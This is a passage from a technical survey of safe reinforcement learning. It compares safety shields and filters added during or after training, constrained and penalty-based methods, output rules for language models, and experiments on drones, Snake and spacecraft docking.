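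A policy trained without restrictions enters branch 1, takes the forbidden action and receives a reward of 10. If engineers then add a shield that replaces the forbidden action with the permitted one, the policy still enters branch 1, because that branch yielded 10 in training, but it now receives 0. If the shield had been active during training, the policy would have learned that branch 1 yields 0 and would have taken branch 2 for a reward of 6.

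Constrained reinforcement learning gives yet another result. With a limit of one violation in five episodes, the best policy enters branch 1 a fifth of the time and earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 on average. The multiplier, which is the penalty per violation, is then 4, because that penalty lowers the value of the forbidden action to 10 − 4 = 6, the same as branch 2.

| Method | Choice at the fork | Average reward | Violations in five episodes |
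|---|---|---|---|
| Training without restrictions | Branch 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Shield added after training | Branch 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shield present in training | Branch 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Budget of one violation in five | Branch 1 a fifth of the time | 6.8 | 1 |

The late shield does badly because, like the water tank shield, it checks future steps only for violations. Entering branch 1 passes that check because a permitted action is available there, even though that action is worthless. If the rule also compared the best permitted reward in each branch, it would block branch 1, and the policy would earn 6 without retraining.

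The reward lost by adding the shield late depends on the rewards in each branch. If the permitted action in branch 1 gave a reward of 7 instead of 0, the policy with the late shield would get 7, and so would a policy trained behind the shield. Adding a shield late loses no reward, compared with training behind it, whenever the policy's earlier choices would still be the best ones with the forbidden actions removed.

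### Penalties and budgets

In the fork example, a fixed penalty of more than 4 per violation also sends the policy to branch 2, so changing the objective produces the same behaviour as a shield present in training. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for systems without randomness. If failure is avoidable from the start, and follows within a fixed time once it becomes unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much as any safe policy can.

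The required penalty can be enormous, though. If a mistake makes a crash unavoidable 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the penalty to about 1/38,000 of its size as valued at the step where the mistake happens. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and training may not find one. Massiani and colleagues note that very large penalties can hamper exploration, which fits the four-legged robot's failure to earn reward under a penalty of 5.

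Budgets above zero are harder to reproduce with a penalty. The best policy always violates the rule when the penalty is below 4 and never violates it when the penalty is above 4. At exactly 4, both branches of the fork are worth 6, so a policy that violates the rule in every episode scores as well as one that never does. No fixed penalty therefore makes violating the rule one time in five better than every alternative. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and note that the best policy under a non-zero budget generally has to randomise, whereas an ordinary objective always has an optimal policy that doesn't.

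The same problem can make the Lagrangian method fail, since it also maximises a weighted sum of reward and cost. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. But no fixed weighting of the three goals guarantees that training will find this policy, and the policy in use when the multiplier updates stop may not be close to it.

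Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after deployment and to train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input. In the fork example, such a policy enters branch 1 whenever the multiplier is below 4. With a step size of 1, each violation raises the multiplier by 0.8 and each clean episode lowers it by 0.2. Starting from 3.8, one violation raises it to 4.6, and four clean episodes bring it back to 3.8. The system therefore breaks the rule once every five episodes and averages a reward of 6.8. But starting from 0, it would first break the rule five times in a row. Their guarantee that the system meets its constraints with nearly the best possible reward also concerns long-run averages.

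### What the theorem on safety filters covers

According to the theorem by Oh and colleagues, training behind a perfect safety filter need not reduce long-run performance. This is consistent with the late shield earning zero, because the two results differ in where the policy has to be optimal.

Oh and colleagues define a filtered environment, in which the filter $\phi$ is part of the world. If the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the environment responds as if the policy had chosen $\phi(s,a)$, and training sees the resulting reward and next state. The filter must be perfect in the sense of the previous section, which makes it the least restrictive one that works. Training must also start inside the safe set, rewards must be bounded, and the environment must not change over time. Under these conditions they prove three claims:

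1. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, however bad the policy is.
2. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges in the filtered environment.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy in the original one.

The proof of the last claim is short. The filter turns every action into a safe one and leaves safe actions alone, so choosing freely and then filtering offers exactly the same options as choosing among safe actions:

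$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\}$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The two problems have the same equation for the value of a state, so they have the same best value.

In the fork example, a policy trained behind the filter reaches 6, the best value in the filtered environment, as the theorem implies. The policy trained without restrictions was optimal in a different environment, where the forbidden action still gave a reward of 10. In the filtered environment it earns 0, so the theorem's guarantee that it will be within 6 of the best safe policy is true but useless.

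The result would also fail with a more cautious filter. If the filter also blocked the action with a reward of 6 and substituted one with a reward of 0, no amount of training with the filter in place could raise the reward above 0.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a walled square. They compared two filters. One uses a neural network to estimate whether the situation is safe. The other simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy. It permits the action only if the car can reach a safe stop. Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than either constrained policy optimization or an unfiltered algorithm whose episodes ended at the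 first violation.

With the filters, final rewards matched or exceeded those of the alternatives. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to clearly higher reward than the other methods, probably because the fastest driving is also the most likely to hit a wall, and the filter prevented crashes that would have wasted training.

These results support the theorem, with some reservations. Neither filter is provably the least restrictive. The violation counts start with the driving policy's 100,000 or 150,000 training steps, so they leave out the backup policy's earlier 2 million steps in a simulator. The comparison with constrained policy optimization is uneven because that method used a smaller network and converged much later. The experiments also did not test a late shield, in which a policy trains freely and receives its filter afterwards.

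A policy trained behind a filter can also stop improving before it gets near the optimum. The drone's shield limits it to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres from a wall. Whether the policy chooses 2, 3 or 5 metres per second, the drone flies at 1 and receives the same reward. If 0.5 would be better still, the policy cannot learn from those rewards that it should slow down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. In its illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy's chosen action stayed outside the safe set through 50 updates, and the filtered action did not reach the best safe one.

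A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the chosen and the executed action. A policy can avoid the penalty by choosing the replacement action itself, so the best attainable reward stays the same, but the penalty now pushes the policy towards safe actions during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that changes of this kind improved final performance and eliminated violations during training. Engineers who want the equivalence that Oh and colleagues prove may therefore have to adjust the objective as well as the actions.

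### Policies that choose at random

A language model usually draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the question is which distribution a constraint produces. The standard retraining objective from the previous section, reward minus β times the divergence from the old policy, has an exact solution. If $x$ is a complete output, the best new policy is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

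where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, for example, an output with a reward of 2 gains a factor of 7.4 over one with a reward of 0. The reason is that the objective can be rewritten, for any policy π, as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

On the right, only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a prior belief, the old policy, with evidence from the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

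Suppose the reward is 0 for a safe output and minus infinity for an unsafe one. The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is then 1 or 0, so the best policy is the old one with its unsafe outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up by the same factor. This is exact conditioning on safety. A shield also blocks unsafe outputs, but if it works one step at a time, the resulting policy can be very different.

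Suppose the old policy first chooses branch A with probability 0.9 and branch B with probability 0.1. Outputs in branch A end safely 10% of the time, and those in branch B 90% of the time. Neither first choice is unsafe in itself, so step-by-step masking, which removes unsafe options as they come up and rescales the rest, leaves that choice at 90/10 and intervenes only later. Exact conditioning on a safe ending gives the branches weights of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9. Both equal 0.09, so the first choice becomes 50/50.

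| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a safe ending | 10% | 90% |
| First choice under step-by-step masking | 90% | 10% |
| First choice under exact conditioning | 50% | 50% |

Masking and exact conditioning both rule out unsafe endings. But masking sends 90% of outputs through a branch that the old policy rarely finished safely, which makes a few previously rare endings more likely. Its divergence from the old policy, as measured in the objective, is 2.08, compared with 1.71 for exact conditioning.

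The formula also gives an exact answer when the penalty is finite. With a penalty of 5β for an unsafe ending, the split is about 51/49 and 3% of outputs are unsafe. With a penalty of 2β, the split is 69/31 and 38% are unsafe, compared with 82% under the old policy.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give the formula for a single step, which shows what masking leaves out:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[e^{(\text{future reward})/\beta} \,\middle|\, s, a\right]$$

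The last factor averages over the ways the old policy might continue after action $a$. Masking replaces this factor with 1 for every action that the rule permits at that moment. The late shield in the fork example makes the corresponding mistake with reward. When actions have later effects, an output rule reliably matches a changed objective only if it evaluates each action by what can follow from it under the constraint.

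### Output rules that weigh the future

One simple rule does this by letting the model finish an output, discarding it if it is unsafe, and trying again. In the example, the rule reproduces the 50/50 split exactly. It needs between five and six attempts on average, because 18% of the old policy's outputs are safe. The rule becomes slow when safe outputs are rare, and it does not work for a robot, which cannot undo a collision.

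Zhou and colleagues train a separate model to predict the rewards that will follow each partial text, and use its predictions to adjust the frozen language model's next-word probabilities. They prove that this method approaches the optimum of the changed objective if the separate model can represent the right predictions. In their experiments, a model with 1 billion parameters guided one with 70 billion.

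An earlier method, *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), also combines a frozen model with predictions of future reward, but it uses the plain average of that reward. Zhou and colleagues object that this does not solve the full objective. Take β = 1, and suppose that one word always leads to a reward of 2, while another leads to 4 or 0 with equal probability, depending on what the model writes next. Both average 2, but the model can be steered towards the continuation worth 4, so the second word should get nearly four times the weight of the first.

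Guiding a frozen model can even work better than training it further. Zhou and colleagues tested a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write down the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary pre-training teaches the model the shortcut of picking the first step at random and then following that path to its end, which succeeds one time in $d$ when there are $d$ paths. Further training with two common reinforcement learning methods never improved on that rate, whereas guiding the frozen model with either Zhou and colleagues' method or controlled decoding gave close to perfect accuracy. Success in this puzzle depends on the first step, so it suits a method that scores first steps by where they lead.

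The one-step formula assumes deterministic transitions. Text generation meets this condition because the next state is the old text plus the new word, but a drone in gusty wind does not, nor does a language-model agent that calls outside tools with unpredictable results. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that when transitions are random, conditioning on success makes a policy seek risk, because the calculation treats good luck as something the policy can choose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the warning and notes that holding the probabilities of chance events at their true values fixes the problem.

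Suppose that in the example chance, not the model's actions, determines whether each branch ends safely, and that an unsafe ending carries a penalty of 5β. With the formula for deterministic transitions, the policy still enters branch A 51% of the time, and about half of all episodes end unsafely. The correct calculation uses the expected penalty in each branch. With it, the policy enters branch A only 14% of the time, and 21% of episodes end unsafely.

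*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents built on models that users can reach only through a company's interface. The method runs several copies of the agent in parallel. At chosen steps, a small trained model scores each unfinished run, and the method tends to drop weak runs and duplicate strong ones. Once it used 25 parallel runs, the method outperformed the same 3-billion-parameter model trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

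The method does not guarantee a better score. On a crafting game with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it scored 0.79, while keeping the best of 15 independent runs scored 0.89. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the method had dropped some promising runs. Their tests measure success at tasks, not safety, and count only the best run. Counting only the best run makes sense in a simulator that can be copied and restarted, but a bank cannot lend to the same applicant 15 times and keep the best outcome.

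### Decisions without later effects

If a decision has no later effects, correcting outputs should be able to match changing the training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this on a large scale for one-off predictions. They compared group-specific cut-offs, the correction that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, with the many methods that build fairness into the data or the training, to see whether the cut-offs do worse.

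Cruz and Hardt used equalised odds as the fairness criterion. It requires equal opportunity and also equal approval rates among people who would fail. They combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, making 20 approaches including the plain models, and trained 50 versions of each approach on every dataset. The main data were five US census datasets, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, on outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The groups were the four largest racial categories. With further tests on two groups and on medical survey data, the study covered about 11,000 models and 11 evaluation tasks.

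Earlier comparisons often put cut-offs at a disadvantage. Researchers required them to give exact equality between groups but allowed other methods some gap, and those methods sometimes started from a more accurate model. Cruz and Hardt instead computed the best cut-offs for any permitted gap. To compare the models equally, they "unprocessed" each one by choosing new cut-offs purely for accuracy, which shows how good its scores are without the fairness requirement. They then took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and applied fair cut-offs to its scores.

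On every dataset, that one model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of statistical error. It also took much less computing time. One of the training methods took about ten times as long to fit as the plain model it was built on.

Fairness training may still have been useful. On three of the five census datasets, the model with the best scores came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such a method helped by producing more accurate scores, and that the cut-offs could then enforce fairness.

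An earlier proof by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions from the available data, adjusting the cut-offs is close to the best way of satisfying equalised odds. Gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees, probably produces such scores on data arranged in tables. Other researchers have constructed cases where cut-offs fall short, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Their data also do not record how decisions affect people's later circumstances, so the finding does not extend to a lender whose approvals and denials change the scores of next year's applicants.

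## What goes wrong when a shield is added to a policy trained without it?

The fork example shows that a late shield can lose all of the available reward, but an invented example cannot show what a late shield usually costs. Brorholt and colleagues measured the cost on five simulated control tasks:

- **Random walk:** cross a finishing line before a deadline, using fast, expensive steps or slow, cheap ones.
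- **Bouncing ball:** keep the ball bouncing with as few hits as possible.
- **Cruise control:** follow another car as closely as possible without crashing, although that car may speed up or brake at any time.
- **Voltage converter:** turn 10 volts into 15, stay within half a volt of the target, and switch as rarely as possible.
- **Oil pump:** keep the oil in a tank between two limits and preferably low, with a pump that must stay off for two seconds once it stops.

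They trained policies with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation, then tested each one without a shield and with a shield added after training. They also trained policies with the shield present. They repeated training and evaluation ten times for each setting, with 1,000 runs per evaluation, and left the penalty out of the final cost.

Unshielded policies trained with low penalties had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties made violations rarer but didn't rule them out. Among the shielded policies, those trained with the shield did better than those that had it added after training.

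Brorholt and colleagues studied cruise control in more detail. When a shield blocks an action, several safe actions may remain, so they tried different ways of choosing the replacement. The policy had been trained with a penalty of 10. A lower cost means the car follows more closely.

| Shield and choice of replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.5 |
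| Added after training, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Added after training, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Added after training, policy's own ranking | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Present in training | 6,912 | not applicable |

With random replacements, adding the shield after training led to a 65% higher cost than training with it. Choosing replacements to reduce cost closed only about 14% of that gap and raised interventions by 29%. This is probably because a replacement rule acts only once the car is already in trouble, and the rest of the time the policy drives as if there were no shield. Choosing replacements by the policy's own ranking of the safe actions did no better than choosing at random, which makes sense because the policy learned that ranking without the shield.

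The number of interventions is also a poor measure of the damage. Of the four late-shield options, the rule with the fewest interventions had the highest cost, and the rule with the most had the lowest.

### Chattering

A policy trained without a shield keeps proposing the actions that training rewarded, including those the shield blocks. Near a safety limit, this causes an oscillation that engineers call chattering, in which the policy steers the system back toward the limit each time the shield pushes it away.

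Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured chattering on a small real drone. The drone was meant to fly back and forth along a line, up to 1.5 metres from the centre, but a filter kept it within 0.75 metres and limited its speed. The controller was a standard hand-designed one, so chattering doesn't require a learned policy. Chattering also appeared in simulations, including some with policies trained by reinforcement learning, even when the filter used a very accurate model.

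| | No filter | Ordinary filter | Filter that looks ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of commands | 2.59 | 30.26 | 6.18 |
| Size of the swing near the limit | – | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Corrections in 497 steps | – | 76 | 194 |

The ordinary filter makes the smallest possible change to the next action, even if that means a larger correction a moment later. The look-ahead filter simulates what the policy would do over the next $M$ steps and minimises the total correction:

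$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} 0.85^{\,j}\,\big\|\pi(x_j) - u_j\big\|^2$$

Here $x_j$ is the predicted state $j$ steps ahead, $\pi(x_j)$ is the action the policy would choose there, and $u_j$ is the filter's action. Setting $M = 1$ gives the ordinary filter. With $M = 10$, the filter intervenes earlier and more gently. It makes more than twice as many corrections, but the largest is about a third smaller.

In simulation, looking ten steps ahead made the filter take about 60% longer to compute each action. Looking ahead also requires the controller's actions in hypothetical states, which are impossible to obtain if the controller is a human pilot.

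Chattering can undermine the safety guarantee as well as performance. The guarantee holds only if the model's errors stay within a known bound. Engineers usually estimate that bound from ordinary motion, and errors during rapid control reversals may exceed it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that the drone could then violate the limit that the filter is meant to enforce.

The other fix is to train the policy with the filter on. In a drone experiment in *Safety Filtering While Training*, a policy trained without a filter followed its path poorly once one was switched on. A policy trained with both the filter and the penalty on corrections described earlier flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

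### Stopping short of the goal

A filter can also stop a system permanently. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) studies controllers that enforce safety strictly but treat progress towards a target as flexible. In the paper's simulation, a point can move in any direction in a plane, and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 lies 3 units above the target. Some paths that started above the obstacle stopped at its top and never reached the target.

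A plain barrier filter has the same problem. Suppose a drone's policy sets its downward speed, in metres per second, equal to its height above the target in metres. The policy also moves the drone towards the vertical line through the target, at a speed equal to six times its sideways distance from that line. Without an obstacle, the drone always reaches the target. But when the drone is at the top of the obstacle, 4.5 metres above the target, the policy commands 4.5 metres per second straight down. The filter replaces this with the closest velocity that doesn't enter the obstacle, which is zero. The drone stops, and because its position no longer changes, the policy repeats the same command forever.

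A small gust might free the drone, depending on the policy. Suppose it is pushed 0.1 metres to the right along the surface:

- The policy steers it back to the left at 0.6 metres per second.
- The filter pushes at right angles to the surface. The surface slopes down to the right here, so part of that push, about 0.3 metres per second, points to the right.
- The drone therefore moves left at about 0.3 metres per second and returns to the top.

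If the policy's sideways factor were 1 instead of 6, it would steer left at only 0.1 metres per second. The filter's push would then be stronger, so the drone would slide around the obstacle and reach the target. Both policies work well on their own, so testing them without the filter would not reveal which one gets stuck.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of these unwanted resting points, which control engineers call undesired equilibria. It proves that a plain barrier filter creates them only at points on the safe set's boundary where the policy pushes directly against it. Their positions don't depend on the choice of barrier function or on how gradually the filter slows the approach. Making the filter gentler therefore doesn't remove them, although changing the policy might.

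Mestres and colleagues also show that for a system moving in a plane around a bounded obstacle, the number of resting points is odd, so there is always at least one. With a factor of 6, the drone has three: the trap at the top and an unstable point on either side of it. With a factor of 1, it has only an unstable point at the top, which is harmless in practice because any disturbance moves the drone off it. They also found that a filter can send a system around an endless loop or ever farther away, even if the policy alone always reaches its target. For one obstacle shape, every policy that would reach the target without the filter has at least one trap with the filter on.

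Researchers have proposed several repairs. Reis and colleagues add a constraint that rotates the controller's measure of progress near an obstacle, so that the controller no longer pushes straight at the surface. They prove that this leaves no resting points on the boundary. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, train the policy and the filter's settings together, using simulated paths of the filtered system. They tried this on three examples:

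| Safe region | Before joint training | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of a disc | Two resting points, one of them a trap | None observed |
| Outside of one round obstacle | One trap | One unstable point |
| Walled area with five obstacles | Three traps and one unstable point | Only unstable points |

After training, every simulated path reached the target without entering an obstacle. But this repair changes the policy, and the main convenience of adding a filter late is that the policy can stay as it is. The examples are also simple, with a point moving in a plane under a linear policy. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) notes that nobody yet fully understands how even such simple systems behave with a filter.

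According to *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026), delays and errors in a real filter's corrections can affect stability while the filter is active. Most existing guarantees cover how well the system stays safe despite such errors, but not whether it still settles at its target.

### Situations that training did not cover

A policy trained without a shield learns what tends to follow from its own actions, not from the actions a shield substitutes for them. If a shield stops a racing car in the middle of a corner, the policy has to continue from a standstill that it may never have encountered in training.

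In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) tested a policy in a small grid world after adding obstacles across its usual route. Without a shield, the policy ran into them. With a plain shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop", it halted in front of the obstacles and stayed there, because it always chose the same move in a given cell and the shield replaced that move every time. The policy also failed without a shield, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shield's corrections.

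One fix is a predictive shield, which checks whether the policy's plan stays safe for the next few steps. If it doesn't, the shield copies the policy's estimates of how good each action is in the nearby cells. It then simulates moves from those cells under the safety rule and updates the copy with the results. The policy uses the updated copy to pick its next move, and its original estimates stay unchanged.

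Simulating only the immediate step still left the policy going around in a loop. Looking one step further let it find a way past the obstacles. Its routes were then 6% longer than the shortest possible ones, averaged over several starting cells, or 5% longer with one more step of prediction. Part of the excess came from occasional random moves, which Jin and colleagues kept so that the policy could escape from loops. Retraining in the changed world found the shortest routes.

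The method may not scale easily. Each extra step of prediction takes more computing time, and obstacles that move on their own make prediction much harder. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that can move one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid. A shield that had to rule out every possible collision would then leave the policy few moves.

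### Many proposals, one action

Training the policy with the shield in place would help with several of these faults, but projection makes that training harder because different proposed actions can lead to the same executed action, a problem called action aliasing.

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with projection. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the theorem on safety filters. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy, so the training algorithm calculates how a small change in the policy's proposal would change the executed action and uses the result to update the policy.

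Suppose a drone's policy chooses a forward speed and a sideways speed, and the filter limits only the forward one. Above the limit, the effect of small changes in the proposal on the executed speeds is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row and column stand for forward speed and the second for sideways speed. The zero in the top left corner means proposing a slightly lower forward speed changes nothing, so the algorithm gets no signal to reduce it. The algorithm can still improve the sideways speed as usual.

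If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm instead relies on a learned estimate of how good each proposal is, and aliasing affects training only through that estimate. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. But after they added a penalty for unsafe proposals, making the filter part of the policy matched or beat the improved version of the other approach in a range of environments.

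When the policy is frozen, aliasing cannot disrupt learning, but it can hide how unsafe the policy is. Under a limit of 1 metre per second, proposed speeds of 2 and 5 metres per second produce identical flights, so an engineer cannot tell a slightly unsafe policy from a very unsafe one without recording the proposed speeds as well as the executed ones.

### Blocking a risk that the task requires

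Sometimes the safety rule conflicts with the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) includes a task called Refuel, in which a rover crosses a small grid from one corner to the other. Moving uses energy, and the rover can recharge only at certain stations. It has only noisy information about its position and battery level, and the distance it travels with each move is partly random.

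The shield must rule out an empty battery. Whenever the rover is about to go too far from a station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge. The rover can reach the goal only if its moves happen to take it far enough, which may take many attempts. In very short episodes, the shielded policy never reached the goal. An unshielded policy often reached it in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, though it sometimes failed.

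The rover trained with this shield in place, so adding the shield late did not cause the problem, and retraining behind the same shield would not solve it. Longer episodes solved it by giving the rover more chances to get lucky. Another option would be a shield that allows risks below a set threshold. A small risk is probably worth taking if an empty battery only means someone has to fetch the rover, but if it means losing the rover, the slow crossing may be the right behaviour.

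### When a late shield costs little

When a shield is added after training, the policy's earlier choices are most likely to remain the best ones if the shield rarely intervenes, or if a safe action of about equal value is available when it does.

Evade, another task in Carr and colleagues' study, fits this description. A robot with limited vision must reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. The shield often blocked nothing, and when it did block a move, the robot could usually make an equally useful one or stop to scan the area. Shielded and unshielded policies earned similar rewards. This shield was also present in training, so the result is only indirect evidence about shields added later, but a policy has little to adapt to when a shield changes so few of its decisions.

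A shield added after training can also do well when the danger soon passes. Jin and colleagues tested a maze with a gate that was open in training but stayed closed until the third step in the test. The plain shield made the policy wait until the gate opened and then go through, which was the fastest possible route. The predictive shield's routes were about 6% longer than the shortest ones. A policy retrained in the changed maze took the long way around, and its routes were 35% longer. But if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would have been faster than waiting.

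In some tasks, adding a shield after training even improves performance, because the unsafe behaviour was interfering with the task. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis, Chen and Nan (2026) add a learned guardrail to a frozen policy. They train a neural network on recorded movements to predict collisions and near misses. At each step, the guardrail lets a low-risk action through, adjusts a moderately risky one slightly, and hands control to a separate recovery policy if a collision seems likely. The network and the recovery policy keep learning while the system runs.

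| Task | Measure | Policy alone | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Episodes with a collision | 59% | 29% |
| Large maze | Episodes with a collision | 65% | 41% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | Episodes with a collision | 70% | 0% |
| Robot arm moving an object over a wall | Episodes without a collision | 9 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Robot arm moving an object over a wall | Task success | 90% | 95% |

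In one episode of the last task, the original policy got the arm stuck against the wall. The guardrail lifted the arm over, and the original policy then completed the task. The correction put the arm back in a situation the policy could handle, whereas the stop action in the grid world left the agent where it was.

A learned guardrail doesn't need an exact model of the environment, but it lacks the guarantee that such a model provides. In the large maze, two in five episodes still included a collision. The method is therefore better suited to robots that can survive a collision than to robots that must never hit anything.

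## Does a shielded policy learn to behave well, or to depend on the shield?

Brorholt and colleagues' policies did better when they were trained with the shield, but in those comparisons the shield also stayed on after training. Training with a shield might teach a policy to act safely, or the policy might be safe only because the shield catches its mistakes. Researchers distinguish between the two by switching the shield off after training.

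### Snake

Könighofer and colleagues did this with a two-player version of the game Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. At each crossing, the shield estimated the risk of a collision over the next few steps and blocked corridors that were too risky.

Könighofer and colleagues gave one of their agents rewards that encouraged reckless play: 100 points for a win of either kind, 10 for an apple, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. They trained it in four ways, all using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. The strict shield blocked any action with a collision risk above 1%, and the permissive one blocked only those above 50%. In two of the four versions, the agent also lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. Each trained agent then played 1,000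 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive shield and penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, the four agents perform almost equally, because none of them loses through a collision. Without it, the agent trained without a shield is clearly the best. During training, however, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one.

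The unshielded agent crashed many times in training and lost 100 points each time, so it learned to give low estimates to the moves that led to crashes. The agent behind the plain shield never experienced those crashes. Its estimates for blocked moves were guesses based on other moves, so it could rate an unsafe move as highly as a safe one.

The penalty for blocked actions supplied some of the missing information, but it closed only about 45% of the gap between 698 and 870 wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty falls on moves that could lead to a crash later, whereas an unshielded agent loses points right after the move that causes one. The size of the penalty probably matters too. The agent loses the same 100 points for choosing a corridor with a 2% risk of a crash as for one where a crash is certain, so it cannot learn from the penalties which is worse. Once the shield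 is off, the agent can also reach positions that the shield always kept it out of, and it has had no practice in them.

A more cautious agent, which earned nothing for cutting off its opponent, gave similar results. When run without a shield, the version trained without one had the fewest collisions. The penalty clearly helped under the strict shield but not under the permissive one. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with a shield also needs the shield when it runs.

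### Docking a spacecraft

The Snake table appears to be based on one trained agent per row, and training runs can differ a lot by chance. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. Run-time assurance means monitoring a controller and overriding its unsafe commands, so it is a form of shielding.

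Hamilton and colleagues trained policies to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock successfully, the spacecraft must come within 20 metres of the target at less than 0.2 metres per second. On the way, it must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the actions of its current policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which can also learn from actions that came from elsewhere. They tested each trained policy 100 times with the shield and 100 times without.

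These are the results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a shield based on a safe set defined in advance:

| Training | Docked, shield on | Docked, shield off | Steps in violation per episode, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
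| Shield, replacement actions recorded as the policy's own | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Without the shield, the policies in the third row broke the speed limits on two thirds of their steps, although they would have passed the removal test if it had counted only successful dockings. Policies trained with neither a shield nor a penalty broke the limits on about half of their steps. Training behind the shield had made the policies better at docking but had not taught them to obey the speed limits.

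A penalty for interventions solved this problem, even though each intervention subtracted only 0.001 points and docking earned 1 point. The penalty may have worked better than the one in Snake because breaking a speed limit depends only on the spacecraft's current distance and speed, while a violation in Snake can depend on what an opponent does several moves later. Policies trained without a shield but with a penalty for violations learned the limits equally well, though they docked less often.

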